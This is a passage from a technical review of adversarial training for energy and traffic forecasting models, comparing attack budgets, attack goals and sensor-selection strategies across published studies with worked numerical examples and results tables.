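Several later studies base the attack strength on something other than the forecaster's accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* bases it on an attack detector. The defender decides how many false alarms are acceptable, which fixes the detector's alarm threshold. During training, the PGD search stops before the first step that would set off the alarm. The defender therefore sets a number that an operator can judge, such as four or five false alarms a month, instead of a limit in megawatts.

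There is little evidence that this produces better forecasters. The study used one customer's hourly electricity use to compare a forecaster trained this way with one trained under a conventional limit on the input change. The first had 10% less error per unit of attack size, but it faced much larger attacks, and its mean absolute error under attack was higher (225 compared with 154).

On three other data sets, adversarial training reduced the same forecaster's error under attack by 5% for road traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for daily births. The river-flow gain came entirely from better accuracy on unattacked data, since the attack added 1.44 to the error before adversarial training and 2.75 after it.

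Detectability can also set a rougher upper limit. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) studies electricity price forecasts that a factory uses to schedule its production. In plots of the altered inputs, attacks became easier to spot as the attack rate, a strength setting, increased. The study takes 0.1 as the highest rate that could go unrecognised. Training against stronger attacks makes sense only if nobody checks the inputs or the checks might fail.

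The strength of the training attack can also be based on equipment, as the wind-power budget was based on turbine physics. Madabhushi and Dewri's *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training* considers an attacker who switches on household devices. Its training attacks change the latest reading by 4 to 13 kilowatts (kW), roughly what high-wattage devices draw, in only 5% of the training data. An anomaly detector then flags readings that are far from the forecast, so the forecast should not follow a sudden surge.

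They then tested injections from 1 to 100 kW. A simple feed-forward network detected 55% of attacked readings before adversarial training and 99% after training with a variant of FGSM, so its protection extended far beyond the training strengths. Over the same range, a recurrent network's detection rate fell from 51% to 45% after training with a variant of BIM, mostly at high injected power. Training at realistic strengths evidently isn't enough to ensure protection against stronger attacks. The trained models also tended to forecast too low, which could cause false alarms when a household really does use more power.

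A defender with many different series needs an attack strength that adjusts to each. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), a study of attacks on large pretrained forecasters, limits both the share of time steps changed and the change at each step, and multiplies the second limit by the variance of the input. Unless the series are standardised first, the standard deviation would be a better scale, because converting megawatts to kilowatts multiplies the readings and their standard deviation by a thousand but the variance by a million.

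The defender can also train on a range of strengths. In their conference version, Tang and colleagues drew the scaling factor at random between a minimum and a maximum. This approach has support from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained at one strength were robust mainly at that strength, and not at much smaller or larger ones. Drawing strengths uniformly gave robustness over a broader range. The defender still has to choose the maximum, and raising it may reduce a forecaster's clean accuracy, just as a stronger fixed attack does.

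Stratigakos and Andrianesis reduce the drawbacks of preparing for severe cases by letting the forecaster's weights depend on which inputs are missing. They measure strength by the largest number of inputs that may be missing at once, and note that a large number can make a fixed model too cautious. In their linear version, the weights are $w+D\alpha$, where $\alpha$ marks the missing inputs and $D$ holds the corrections, so the forecaster uses $w$ alone when nothing is missing. This works because missing values are easy to identify, but forged values look like any other reading until a detector flags them.

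*Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression* (2022) estimates the severity of the attack from the data. The method drops observations with large residuals, and it bases the proportion it drops on an estimate of how much of the data an attacker has contaminated. A defender whose records contain no attacks has no data for this estimate.

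## Does a load forecaster withstand kinds of attack left out of its training?

Tang and colleagues tested this on the three networks they had selected, one trained on scaling attacks, one on ramping attacks and one on random attacks. All three had a MAPE of about 9.8% on clean data, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary network. They attacked all four networks with each kind of attack at three strengths, using factors of 1.2, 1.6 and 2 for scaling and random attacks and hourly rates of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 for ramping attacks.

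Under strong attacks, each finalist had a lower error than the ordinary network, even when the attack came from a family left out of its training. The finalists performed similarly to one another. Under weak attacks or none, they did slightly worse than the ordinary network. These results appear only as plotted curves, so it is hard to tell how large the benefit was, or whether each finalist had a small advantage against the family it was trained on.

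In this experiment, then, protection did carry over. Whether it would do so elsewhere depends on why it happened here.

### Were the training attacks equally large?

Tang and colleagues attribute the similar performance to the training data. They say the total changes to the training inputs become similar once the clean error is fixed, but this contradicts their own settings.

| Training attack | Readings changed | Largest change | Sum of relative changes | Sum of changes in log readings |
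|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling: double the last two hours | 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 1.39 |
| Ramping: 12 hours at a rate of 0.04 | 10 of the 12 | 20% | 1.2 | 1.12 |
| Random: multiply a tenth of the week by 1.8 | about 17 | 80% | 13.4 | 9.9 |

The networks had the same clean error, but by either sum, the random attack used in training was about ten times as large as the ramp.

A weaker version of the explanation might still hold if only changes on the last day are counted, since the ordinary network responded most to recent hours. The random attack spreads its changes over the whole week, so on average only 2.4 of the changed hours fall on that day. That day's changes in the log readings sum to 1.39 for scaling, 1.12 for ramping and 1.41 for random attacks. But the last day is a convenient choice, because the random attack's total would be 0.7 over the last 12 hours and 2.8 over the last two days.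 Settling the matter would require weighting each hour by the network's sensitivity to it.

### How unfamiliar were the unseen attacks?

The three families of attack are similar. In the plotted comparisons, they all raise some readings and leave the rest unchanged, differing only in which hours they change and by how much. If the forecast rises with each of those readings, all three push it upward. An attack that raised Monday's readings and lowered Sunday's would have been a harder test.

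The experiment also covered only one zone, one test year and one small network. A larger network might more easily learn to recognise its training attack, and that training would then protect it less against other kinds of attack.

Tang and colleagues add that the forecasters would perform similarly if an attacker combined several families of attack, but they don't test this. The claim is plausible when all the attacks raise the readings, because their effects on the log inputs add up to another upward attack. It is less plausible when the attacker raises some readings and lowers others.

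### How an offset could produce the same curves

A less encouraging explanation for the results is that the three finalists may have learned only an offset that lowers every forecast, as a linear model can. If so, networks with equal clean error would have equal offsets and respond identically to every attack, whatever its family. They would do better than the ordinary network under strong upward attacks and worse under weak ones or none, which is the pattern in the plots.

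An offset that lowered every forecast by 7.4% of the true load would raise the ordinary network's MAPE from 7.6% to 9.8%. This rough estimate assumes that the network's percentage errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, in which case a MAPE of 7.6% implies a standard deviation of about 9.5%. The next table compares the two networks under attacks that shift the forecast by a given percentage of the true load.

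| Shift caused by the attack | MAPE of ordinary network | MAPE with the offset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| +10% | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| +30% | 30.0% | 22.7% |
| −10% | 11.4% | 17.7% |
| −30% | 30.0% | 37.4% |

The offset reduces the error whenever the attack raises the forecast by more than half the offset, or 3.7%, and increases it under every attack that lowers the forecast. It does not change how sensitive the network is to its inputs.

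The published clean errors only partly fit this explanation. On log inputs, the offset should grow with the logarithm of the scaling factor. If doubling two hours produces an offset of 7.4%, multiplying them by 1.2 should produce an offset of about 2% and a clean MAPE of 7.8%. The actual MAPE was 8.2%, so training probably also reduced accuracy in another way, unless the ordinary network was already biased. If clean windows stayed in the training data, an offset alone would not have fitted them. The finalists may well have combined a smaller offset with some real loss of sensitivity. Testing them with downward attacks could distinguish the two effects.

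### Attacks that lower the forecast

Downward attacks also matter in practice. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) attacked forecasts of Switzerland's electricity load by altering the temperature forecasts that the models take as input, but not the load history. Changes of at most 4°F (2.2°C) raised the MAPE of three kinds of neural network from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%.

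For the recurrent network, which reads its inputs one time step at a time, attacks that lowered the forecast usually increased the error more than attacks that raised it. This result doesn't support the idea that upward attacks are the worst case. However, it comes from temperature attacks, and a forecaster may respond differently to forged load readings.

Chen and colleagues also simulated how the errors would affect a power system with seven generators. The operator schedules generators a day ahead using the forecast and then has to meet the true load. When the forecast was too high, the operator started more generators than necessary, which on some days added as much as the cost of four or five hours of normal operation. When the forecast is too low, too few generators may be running. Over ten weeks of attacks that lowered the forecast by changing temperatures by up to 4°F, the operator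 had to cut off some customers on 27% or 31% of days, depending on how the attacker searched for the changes. On at least 85% of days, the load at some point rose faster than the scheduled generators could follow.

An offset learned from upward attacks therefore makes forecasts err low, which is the more dangerous direction, even on days without an attack. The simulated operator kept a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. Forecasts 7.4% too low would use up that reserve without any attack, although generators come in large units, which often leaves some spare capacity. The defender would reduce the damage from attacks that mostly cost money but accept more damage from attacks that can cause blackouts.

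An attacker may also raise the forecasts for some locations while lowering others. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended the simulation to a standard test grid with 14 connection points, where the operator uses a separate load forecast for each location. At each location it targets, the attack computes the highest and lowest forecasts it can cause and keeps whichever seems more likely to disrupt the generator schedule.

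The grid's total generating capacity was more than 1.5 times the yearly peak load, and clean forecasts never led to customers losing power. But an attacker who knew the grid's layout and could change temperatures by 5°F caused power cuts on more than 100 of 122 test days. Tampering with the forecast for one location was enough to cause cuts on more than 40 days. An offset would help at locations where the attacker raises the forecast but make things worse where the attacker lowers it.

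### Training against both directions

*Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* builds both directions into training. Its attacker blocks some of six weather inputs, and the operator fills the gaps with zeros or averages. An optimiser finds which inputs to block for the highest possible forecast and which to block for the lowest. The training loss is then

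$$L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{max}}+L_{\text{min}}$$

where the last two terms are the losses when the attacker has pushed the forecast as high or as low as possible. Lowering every forecast reduces the first of these but increases the second, so an offset gains little unless attacks are much stronger in one direction than the other.

The same study compared blocking inputs with altering them on an ordinary network, and the more harmful method depended on whether the attack raised or lowered the forecast. In attacks that raised it, blocking did about as much damage as changing each input by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but less than larger changes did. In attacks that lowered it, blocking up to all six inputs and replacing them with averages did more damage than altering them at every strength tested. A defender who compared the two methods only on attacks that raised the forecast would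 have seen altering inputs as the greater danger.

The study's measure of damage would also help with the load templates. It compares a model's forecast under attack with its forecast on clean input, so a constant offset mostly cancels out. A forecaster that moves from 93 MW to 121 MW under attack has shifted by about 30%, the same as one that moves from 100 MW to 130 MW, even though the first ends up closer to a true load of 100 MW. Applying this measure to the three finalists would show how much sensitivity they had lost.

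The reported gains from this training are against blocked inputs, the same kind of attack the model was trained on. They are evidence that a forecaster can gain protection in both directions with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs, but they don't establish that training on blocked inputs protects against altered ones.

### Attacks on inputs other than load

Tang and colleagues' network takes only past loads as input, so their templates can alter all of its inputs. Many utilities also use weather data, which an attacker could alter too.

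*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (2025) examines how utilities restore power after an outage. The attacker alters the load forecaster's weather inputs because they are more vulnerable than the others. The attacker can query the forecaster but knows nothing about its internal workings. The resulting forecasts can lead operators to reconnect more load than the grid can supply, causing the restoration to fail.

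Training on forged load readings could make a forecaster more vulnerable to attacks on its temperature inputs. If only the load history is forged during training, the forecaster may learn to rely less on load and more on temperature, similar to the shift in weight between readings in the earlier three-reading example. Chen and colleagues attacked only ordinary forecasters, so they didn't test whether this happens.

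### Defences without a training attack

Robust regression avoids the choice of training attack by limiting the influence of suspicious observations. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, apply it to load forecasting. Their model gives each observed load its own correction $z_i$ for possible tampering. If $r_i$ is the difference between the observed load and the model's fit, the correction is

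$$z_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |r_i|\le\sqrt{\delta}\\ r_i-\delta/r_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ sets the threshold. With $\delta=1$, a difference of 0.5 counts in full, but a difference of 10 gets a correction of 9.9 and only 0.1 remains. The larger the forgery, the less of it is left to distort the fit, and the rule treats upward and downward changes alike.

Song and Wang fitted the model to two years of loads from New England and tested it on a third. On clean data, its MAPE averaged 4.10% across ten data sets, almost the same as that of ordinary regression. They then raised or lowered up to 80% of the load values at random. They report much better robustness, but the preprint is unfinished and gives the results under attack only as plots.

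These attacks also corrupt the records used to fit the model, so they are poisoning attacks. The method does not apply its corrections once the model is in use, so a forged input at prediction time reaches the fitted model uncorrected. The method could help a defender whose historical data may contain forgeries, but it does not replace adversarial training.

Bayesian methods are another candidate. The study of blocked inputs mentions an earlier deep load forecaster that relies on Bayesian inference for robustness. To compare such a forecaster fairly with the three finalists, a tester would need to match their clean error and apply the same templates in both directions.

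## Does training against general damage protect against attacks that steer the forecast?

An attacker may want a particular error rather than the largest one. An electricity trader, for example, profits only if the forecast errs in the direction that favours their trades, and a very large error may alert the operator. Adversarial training usually prepares the forecaster only for attacks that maximise the error. To test whether this is enough, Heinrich and colleagues trained wind-power forecasters only against such attacks, then tested them on attacks designed to steer the forecast.

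### Three goals for an attacker

Heinrich and colleagues sort attacks on forecasters by goal:

- An untargeted attack makes the error as large as possible, whichever way the forecast moves. This is the inner maximum of the min-max objective.
- A semi-targeted attack makes the error as large as possible while keeping the forecast within limits, such as 50% to 75% of installed capacity.
- A targeted attack brings the forecast as close as possible to a curve $y_{adv}$ that the attacker has chosen.

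PGD can pursue all three. In a targeted attack, each step reduces the distance between the forecast and $y_{adv}$. In a semi-targeted attack with lower limit $a$ and upper limit $b$, PGD maximises

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)-1000\cdot L_{[a,b]}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $L_{[a,b]}$ measures how far the forecast lies outside the limits. The heavy weight makes entering the range much more important than adding to the error.

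A targeted attack also needs less information than the other two, which use the true outcome $y$, which nobody knows when the forecast is made. In its untargeted attack, *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* therefore replaces $y$ with the model's forecast plus a little noise. Without the noise, the gradient of the squared error would be zero and the search could not start.

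### A budget based on turbine physics

The study covers two kinds of forecaster. For each of ten Australian wind farms, a small recurrent network (an LSTM) forecasts the farm's power output for the next eight hours from its output over the past 12 hours and the wind speeds predicted for those eight. For all of Germany, a convolutional network (CNN) estimates each hour's output from five hourly weather maps, each with 100 × 85 grid points. Heinrich and colleagues trained eight CNNs on different periods between 2019 and 2021, each with about five months of training data and three months of test data.

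The attacker can again shift only the wind speeds, by at most 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second. The 10% limit on the resulting change in true output comes from the steepest part of the power curve for one turbine, the Enercon E-115.

The same calculation can test whether a forecast's response is physically sensible. If the wind were 0.5 metres per second stronger all over Germany, national output should rise by no more than about 10% of capacity, so a forecast that rises by much more is wrong even for the altered weather. The test is approximate because the standard deviation of wind speed differs between data sets and the Australian farms may use different turbines.

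The steering attacks had the same norm, budget, inputs and 100 search steps as the untargeted PGD attacks used in training. The experiment therefore tests only whether protection carries over to attacks with a different goal, not whether it extends to larger changes, forged power measurements or other search methods.

### Scoring a steered forecast

An attack can miss its target and still ruin the forecast, so Heinrich and colleagues measure both outcomes. Let $E$ be the root mean square error (RMSE) of the clean forecast and $E_{adv}$ that of the attacked forecast. Let $D$ and $D_{adv}$ be the distances of the same two forecasts from the attacker's target, also measured by RMSE. The performance robustness score (PRS) and deformation robustness score (DRS) are

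$$\text{PRS}=\min\big(e^{\,1-E_{adv}/E},\,1\big),\qquad \text{DRS}=\min\big(e^{\,1-D/D_{adv}},\,1\big)$$

PRS falls as the attack increases the error, and DRS falls as the forecast approaches the target. For semi-targeted attacks, the distance is to the nearest edge of the range. The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{TARS}=\frac{2\cdot\text{PRS}\cdot\text{DRS}}{\text{PRS}+\text{DRS}}$$

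It runs from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust) and is low if either part is low.

For example, suppose the true output is 40% of capacity, the clean forecast is 45% and the attacker's target is 75%. The attack moves the forecast to 50%. The error doubles from 5 to 10 points, so PRS is $e^{1-2}$ = 0.37. The distance to the target shrinks from 30 to 25 points, so DRS is $e^{1-1.2}$ = 0.82. TARS is 2 × 0.37 × 0.82 / (0.37 + 0.82) = 0.51. The forecast is still far from the attacker's target, but TARS is about half its value without an attack, mostly because the error doubled.

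### Results for the German forecaster

Adversarial training cut the CNN's RMSE under untargeted PGD from 46.18% of installed capacity to 7.77%, but raised its error on unattacked data from 5.24% to 6.22%. Before this training, the attack must have moved the forecasts by at least about 41 percentage points on average, four times what the change in wind could justify.

The protection extended to all eight steering goals. The next table gives the average scores. Heinrich and colleagues calculate TARS for each forecast before averaging, so the average TARS does not equal the harmonic mean of the two averages beside it.

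| Attacker's goal | TARS, ordinary training | TARS, adversarial training | DRS, adversarial training | PRS, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% of capacity | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 25–50% | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 50–75% | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 75–100% | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Rising curve | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Falling curve | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
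| Constant output | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Zigzag | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The zigzag, an unrealistic goal, tested how arbitrarily an attacker could shape the forecast, and the ordinary CNN followed it almost perfectly. For each of the four target curves, at least three quarters of the ordinary CNN's forecasts had a TARS of practically zero, whereas at least three quarters of the trained CNN's scored above 0.55. Some attacks on the trained CNN still succeeded.

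The break-even formula used for load forecasting suggests that the training is worthwhile here. The training adds 0.98 points of error on clean data and removes 38.41 points under untargeted attack. If every point of error is equally harmful, the training is worthwhile once attacks affect 2.5% of forecasts, or about nine days a year.

### Why the protection carries over

A forecast that stays close to the truth cannot also be close to a target that is far from it. By the triangle inequality,

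$$\text{RMSE}(\hat y_{adv},y_{adv})\;\ge\;\text{RMSE}(y,y_{adv})-\text{RMSE}(\hat y_{adv},y)$$

where $\hat y_{adv}$ is the attacked forecast. If no permitted change can push the error above 8 points, a forecast aimed at a target 40 points from the truth will stay at least 32 points short. But a target only 5 points from the truth may be within reach, so training against general damage protects least against modest, plausible steering.

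The DRS values in the table fit this. German wind output is usually well below half of capacity, so the 25–50% range is often close to the actual output. The DRS is only 0.54 for that range, compared with 0.78 and 0.89 for the two higher ranges. The lowest range is harder to interpret because a forecast already inside the attacker's range automatically gets a DRS of 1.

Modest forecast errors can still be expensive if they push prices in a harmful direction. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* tests a "mirror" attack on German electricity price forecasts, which flips each day's predicted prices around their mean and triples their distance from it. If the forecast is €40, €60 and €110 per megawatt-hour, the mean is €70 and the attack's target is €160, €100 and −€50. A factory that believed these prices would use the most power in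 the hour that is actually most expensive. When the changes were small enough to be hard to spot, flexible production kept about 90% of its financial advantage over steady operation. The direction of the changes mattered more than their size in this study, so a defender who checks only the average error could miss the attacks that cost the most.

### What the untargeted search missed

Seven of the eight steering attacks damaged the trained CNN's accuracy more than the untargeted attack did, even though the untargeted attack was the one designed to damage it. The last column of the table shows a PRS of 0.61 to 0.79 under those seven attacks, compared with 0.82 under the untargeted attack. Heinrich and colleagues do not discuss this difference. Since the steering attacks had the same budget, the untargeted search cannot always have found the worst permitted change.

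The likely reason is that untargeted PGD starts by enlarging whatever error already exists. If the true output is 12% of capacity and the forecast is 10%, the search pushes the forecast down, but even at zero the error is only 12 points. Pushing it up to 30% would give an error of 18 points. Enlarging the existing error is always the best choice against a linear forecaster, but a network may respond much more strongly in one direction than in the other. Consistent with this, the lowest PRS values come from attacks that steer towards high output. More steps would probably not have helped, because Heinrich and colleagues chose 100 after finding that doubling the number made the attack no more successful.

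A simple remedy is to search twice, once for the highest forecast and once for the lowest, and keep whichever is further from the actual value. For a single output, the squared error is always largest at one of these two extremes. Stratigakos and Andrianesis note that earlier studies of energy forecasting found worst cases this way. The remedy suits the German CNN, which estimates one hour at a time.

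The 7.77% error therefore understates what an attacker could do within the budget. Training used the same incomplete search, so a two-way search might have produced a more robust forecaster. Heinrich and colleagues also did not train any network on steering attacks, so their results do not show how much better a defender could do by preparing for a specific goal.

### Single wind farms gained little

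The LSTMs were fairly robust before adversarial training. Untargeted PGD raised their average RMSE from 12.90% of capacity to 15.30%, and their TARS was at least 0.78 under every steering attack. Adversarial training improved TARS slightly, from 0.78–0.84 to 0.82–0.88 for the four ranges and from 0.86–0.90 to 0.90–0.93 for the four curves.

Judged by average error, the training was hardly worthwhile. It lowered the RMSE under attack by 0.31 points, to 14.99%, but raised the clean RMSE by 0.34 points, to 13.24%. Attacks would have to affect more than half of all forecasts for the gain to outweigh the loss, unless errors under attack were much more harmful than errors on clean data.

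Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. An attacker can alter eight wind speeds in an LSTM's input but 42,500 values for each hour that the CNN forecasts, and many tiny changes can add up to a large one. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the LSTMs and the CNN also differ in design, data and task. PRS also favors the LSTMs, because it measures damage relative to clean error, and their clean error is higher. An extra 5 points of error would give a PRS of 0.68 for an LSTM with the average clean error and 0.39 for the ordinary CNN.

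They suggest forecasting individual farms robustly and scaling the results up to a region. Nobody yet knows whether this would be as accurate as using weather maps.

### Later attacks and defences

Newer steering attacks vary in scope and strength as well as in goal. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* builds its targets from the model's own forecast by scaling it, flipping it, adding a steady drift or shifting it a few steps. Attacks on the overall shape worked better than attacks on a short stretch. Raising the attack budget beyond a certain point brought the forecast no closer to the target and sometimes made it overshoot, so a test that uses only the largest budget could underestimate the threat. The study leaves adversarial training to future work.

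*Fre-CW* (2025) searches for attacks differently, comparing the forecast with the target both hour by hour and by the cycles that make up each curve. It reports that this produces stronger and less noticeable attacks. Protection against PGD may not extend to this search if the protected model only makes the gradients PGD follows less useful.

The physical budget also leaves out some attacks. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on renewable-energy forecasts for assuming that the attacker can directly alter a weather forecast or past generation data. Its attacker instead corrupts the observations fed into an AI weather model, and can change forecasts of extreme weather while barely changing the statistics of the observations. The resulting error in wind speed is not limited to 0.5 metres per second. A wind-power model that responded correctly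 to the false weather would still give a false forecast, and making it less sensitive to weather inputs would also make it worse at predicting the effects of real storms.

Some recent defences screen the forecaster's inputs instead of changing the forecaster. The detector in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) needs no knowledge of the attack and only a small amount of clean data to set its alarm thresholds. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, argue that adversarial training can take a lot of computation for large pretrained forecasters and can fit known attacks too closely. The wind-power results weaken the second objection for attacks whose goals differ from those used in training, but not for attacks that differ in other ways.

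Shi and colleagues' system detects suspicious electricity-demand inputs and repairs them using similar clean periods from the same customer. Its best version had an F1 score above 0.91 for each of two attacks on three data sets. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Repair brought the altered inputs up to 83% closer to the clean ones. However, the detector learns from examples labelled as clean or attacked, so its designer still has to choose training attacks.

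## How many inputs should the training attack change, and which ones?

Traffic forecasting suits this question because one forecaster may take readings from hundreds of road sensors, and an attacker may control only some of them. The sensors report speeds or vehicle counts every five minutes, and the forecaster uses the past hour of readings from all of them to predict the next hour at each. The leading models are graph neural networks, which pass information between sensors that are connected in the road network, so a false reading at one sensor can distort forecasts at others. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) altered speeds at 10% of the sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the morning peak, accuracy fell by 60% at the altered sensors and by up to 47% at their neighbours.

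### A limit on sensors and a limit on changes

The main study of adversarial training for traffic is by Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*. Their attacker faces two limits, much like the one in the multivariate work described earlier. The permitted inputs at time $t$ are

$$\Psi_t=\{X_t+\Delta_t\cdot I_t:\ \|I_t\|_0\le\eta,\ \|\Delta_t\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

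where $X_t$ holds the true readings and $\Delta_t$ the changes. The diagonal matrix $I_t$ has a 1 for each altered sensor and a 0 for every other, and $\|I_t\|_0$ counts the ones. So η limits the number of sensors and ε limits the changes. If three sensors read 60, 62 and 58 mph, with η = 1 and ε = 10 mph, the attacker may report 50 mph at the first or 72 mph at the second, but not both.

PGD can find harmful changes for a given set of sensors. Choosing the set is harder, because there are about 10⁴⁴ ways to pick 32 sensors out of 325.

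Liu, Liu and Jiang derive an upper limit on the damage that shows how η and ε trade off. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are the network's outputs without and with the attack, then

$$\|Z-Z'\|_2^2\le(\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\,\varepsilon^2\,\eta$$

Here λ bounds the network's weights, β depends on its activation function, $C$ is the largest number of connections at any sensor and $L$ is the number of layers. Altering four times as many sensors raises the limit as much as doubling the change at each. But the limit is far too loose to guarantee anything in practice, because the first factor is 100 million even with ten connections, four layers and λβ = 1.

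### Fixed, random and gradient-based selection

A fixed rule picks the same sensors every time, such as those with the most connections (the highest degree) or the highest PageRank, which also counts how well connected a sensor's neighbours are. Random selection draws a new set at each training step. In experiments by Liu, Zhang and Liu, the forecaster had less error under attack when trained with random selection than with either fixed rule.

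The linear forecaster illustrates a possible reason. If training always adds noise to the same tenth of the sensors, it penalises only their weights, and the forecaster can rely more on the others, as in the three-reading example. Random selection penalises every sensor's weight, though only a tenth as much. The comparison with a weight penalty is limited, though, because Liu, Liu and Jiang also tried an ordinary L2 penalty on the network's weights, and it failed to protect against their attack.

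Their own selector, TNDS (time-dependent node saliency), scores each sensor by averaging the gradient of the forecaster's loss over a batch of examples, setting negative values to zero, and taking the L2 norm of the result. The attack then alters the sensors with the highest scores, and this set changes with the traffic.

TNDS selects sensors well, but it does not guarantee the worst-case choice. It discards negative gradients, which indicate that lowering a reading would increase the error. A sensor that would do great harm if it reported false congestion could therefore get a score of zero. Averaging over a batch can also cancel gradients that point in different directions on different examples.

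### Learning which sensors to alter

Liu, Zhang and Liu train a second network, the policy, to choose the sensors. It takes the past hour of traffic as input and picks sensors one at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. Its reward is

$$r=L(\Omega_{\text{policy}})-L(\Omega_{\text{TNDS}})$$

where $L(\Omega)$ is the forecaster's squared error when an attack alters the sensors in the set Ω.

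The subtraction matters because the forecaster becomes more robust during training, so the error falls whatever the policy picks. Suppose the policy's choice gives an error of 10 early in training and 4 later, while TNDS gives 8 and then 2. If the reward were the error alone, it would fall from 10 to 4, as if the policy had become much worse. With the subtraction, the reward stays at 2 because the policy has kept its lead over TNDS.

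To save computation, Liu, Zhang and Liu calculate the reward using random noise on the selected sensors instead of PGD. This shortcut is questionable because noise did much less harm than PGD to the German wind-power network, and the sensors that matter most under noise may not be those that matter most under a directed attack. After training the policy alongside one forecaster, they freeze the policy and use its selections to train a new forecaster.

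### Using the previous model as a teacher

When the altered sensors keep changing, the forecaster may lose protection that it gained earlier. With random selection of 10%, a given sensor is on average altered only once in ten draws, and the weights go on changing in between. Liu, Zhang and Liu call this forgetting. Their remedy adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\big(f(x')-y\big)^2+\alpha\big(f(x')-f_{\text{prev}}(x)\big)^2$$

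Here $x'$ is the altered input, $x$ is the clean original, and the teacher $f_{\text{prev}}$ is the forecaster from the previous pass through the training data. The value of α is set to 0.4.

Up to a constant factor and an added constant, this loss is the squared distance between the forecast and a single blended target,

$$\frac{y+\alpha f_{\text{prev}}(x)}{1+\alpha}$$

With α = 0.4, the target is a weighted average of the true value (71%) and the teacher's forecast (29%). If the true speed is 60 mph and the teacher forecasts 53 mph, the target is 58 mph.

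The teacher receives only the clean input, so its forecast contains no direct information about which sensors earlier attacks altered or how. It probably makes the targets less noisy, because a forecast leaves out much of the random variation in real traffic. Liu, Zhang and Liu's results would fit this explanation. The main benefit they attribute to the teacher is a lower standard deviation between training runs, by 60% on one data set and 27% on the other. Steadier training is useful, but it doesn't show that the forecaster still resists earlier attacks. Testing each saved forecaster on those attacks would measure forgetting directly.

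### A very large budget

The two data sets come from California's highway monitoring system. PEMS-BAY contains speeds from 325 sensors, and PEMS-D4 contains vehicle counts from 307. The main forecaster is Graph WaveNet, which learns the connections between sensors from the data. The training attack alters the readings from 10% of the sensors. The main tests alter 20%, and further tests go up to 100%.

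The attack budget is 0.5 in both training and testing, on data scaled from 0 to 1, so an attacker can shift a value by half the full range. If speeds run from 0 to 80 mph, the attacker can change 65 mph to 25 mph, which can make a free-flowing road appear jammed. Liu, Liu and Jiang use the same budget and describe their limit as imperceptible to humans, which is hard to accept for a change this large. The wind-power attacks had a far smaller budget.

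PGD's search is weak relative to its budget. It takes five steps of 0.1, so a reading can reach the limit only if all five steps move it in the same direction.

### What the choice of sensors changed

The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the forecast error. It is measured in miles per hour for PEMS-BAY and vehicles per five minutes for PEMS-D4. Standard deviations over five runs are in brackets. The policy rows also include the teacher.

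| Data | Selection in training | Clean | Random test attack | TNDS test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY | No adversarial training | 1.78 (0.05) | 6.42 (0.82) | 7.82 (0.74) |
| | Random | 1.89 (0.15) | 2.19 (0.15) | 2.20 (0.15) |
| | TNDS | 1.94 (0.13) | 2.19 (0.12) | 2.23 (0.15) |
| | Learned policy | 1.80 (0.08) | 2.02 (0.06) | 2.09 (0.07) |
| PEMS-D4 | No adversarial training | 22.4 (0.5) | 84.8 (8.1) | 106.2 (13.6) |
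| | Random | 23.7 (1.0) | 26.2 (1.3) | 28.1 (1.2) |
| | TNDS | 24.7 (2.5) | 27.8 (2.4) | 27.5 (1.5) |
| | Learned policy | 24.4 (1.7) | 25.7 (1.0) | 27.5 (1.0) |

Training with random selection removes most of the damage, even from the strongest selector. Training with TNDS instead brings no clear benefit against TNDS attacks. The forecaster trained with TNDS does slightly worse against them than the one trained with random selection on PEMS-BAY, and slightly better on PEMS-D4.

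The difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/5}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations. Differences of less than about two standard errors can easily be chance. The two TNDS comparisons come to 0.3 and 0.6 standard errors, while the gain from adversarial training itself is about 11 on PEMS-BAY under random selection.

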